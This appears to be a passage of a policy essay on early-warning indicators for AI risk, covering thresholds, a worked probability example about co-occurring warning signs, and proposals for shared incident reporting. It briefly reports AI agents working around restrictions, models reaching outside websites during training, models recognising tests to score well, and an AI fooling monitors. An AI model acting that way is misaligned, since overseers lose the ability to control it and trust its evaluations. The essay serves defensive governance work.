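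Some of these events had happened, at least in part, by the end of 2024. In spring 2023, leaders of the main AI companies signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, which drew politicians' attention along with other warnings. In 2024, the start-up Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion with practically no product. This prompted no comparable response and probably encouraged other investors. The list also included a false reassurance, in which an AI passes a test of humanlike conversation, does nothing dangerous, and people conclude that AI is safe. Something close to this happened with the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

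The incidents of 2026 produced more specific responses. After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen American states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general reportedly began an investigation. OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

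Unlike a large investment, these incidents had a victim, a date and a company that had to account for them. The comparison covers only a few events, and some of the responses may not last, but it suggests that an indicator is more likely to lead to action if it identifies who must explain what happened.

### Thresholds with and without a storyline

A government could set thresholds without adopting any scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These thresholds also avoid the vivid detail that led Tetlock's experts to overestimate the likelihood of many outcomes. Stix and colleagues go further and recommend limiting a system's access and permissions, which doesn't require knowing its goals or capabilities.

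Separate thresholds don't account for how a sign's meaning can change when other signs are present. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is dangerous because it is better than human researchers, works on its own successor, is monitored only by weaker AI systems and belongs to a company that is afraid to stop. Any one of these could be fairly harmless alone. IST's scale accounts for combinations, but it treats any three indicators as equivalent to any other three.

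An invented example shows how much it can matter that two warning signs tend to occur together. Suppose AI greatly speeds up research in 50% of dangerous cases, and a company weakens its monitoring in 50%. Both happen in 40% of dangerous cases because the same race drives them. In harmless cases, the speed-up happens 30% of the time and weaker monitoring 10% of the time, independently, so both happen 3% of the time. An observer who initially puts the probability of danger at 5% should raise it to about 41% after seeing both signs. If the observer assumed the signs were independent in dangerous cases too, the estimate would rise to only about 30%.

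The difference is larger when the observer sees only one sign. A speed-up alone raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 8%. But if the observer also knows that monitoring has stayed strong, the probability falls to about 2%, because dangerous cases usually have both a speed-up and weakened monitoring. A simple threshold for speed-ups would have raised the alarm even though the evidence as a whole was reassuring.

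That reassurance depends on whether the scenario is right about which signs occur together. If the real danger came from a system that fooled strong monitoring, the 2% figure would be badly wrong. It would be better to take combinations of signs from several rival scenarios and write each as a threshold, while keeping a few simple limits that apply in every scenario. Officials would then act on observable conditions and use the scenarios to help decide which conditions to combine.

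### Proposals for shared warning systems

A single company sees only its own incidents. In July 2026 Mehta proposed a warning system, modelled on the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, for AI used inside companies. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would send a central coordinator reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches and alignment failures. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists who had agreed beforehand on their first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network.

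The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies. It would raise a signal if, for instance, the same method of breaking safeguards worked against two companies' models within one reporting period. The incidents of 2026 might have produced such a signal, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both worked around restrictions that summer. However, the coordinator would not have found incidents that the companies had missed any sooner than the companies did.

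Mehta would set each model's safeguards partly by an estimate of how much damage it could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems. A powerful model in a closed environment scores close to zero because its reach is tiny. Relying on that score is risky, because research models reached other people's websites during training and testing in 2026. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. If that minimum were 0.01 and the true reach were 0.2, the estimate would still be 20 times too low.

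Another measure counts hours of testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send a model questions count as 200, while 400 hours by equally independent testers with full access to its internals count as 400. A third measure tracks how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Models could score well because they recognise that they are being tested, and companies would have an incentive to train for the score. Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way the system could fail, and proposes standard scoring rules, outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

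The proposal has not been tried. The American agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators have no power to demand reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta warns that a government could use the system to spy on or coerce companies, and suggests legal limits on how officials use the data. Exercises would compare the new system with current arrangements by measuring, among other things, how long it takes to assess a report and how long an intruder keeps access. These would be a more informative test than IST's two exercises.

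Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure in a standard way how much of their AI research is done by AI, which outsiders can only guess. No company wants to be the first to share such figures with competitors and regulators, so the researchers suggest joint voluntary commitments or an agreement arranged by a government. Any shared reporting system must also define which events count. Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing such a system, including whether harm must already have occurred and whether reporters can stay anonymous. For early warning, near misses need to count, and anonymous reports could help when a company would prefer not to know about a problem. The system would also need to record how many tasks agents completed without incident, because otherwise a rise in reports could mean only that people were using AI more or looking more carefully for problems.
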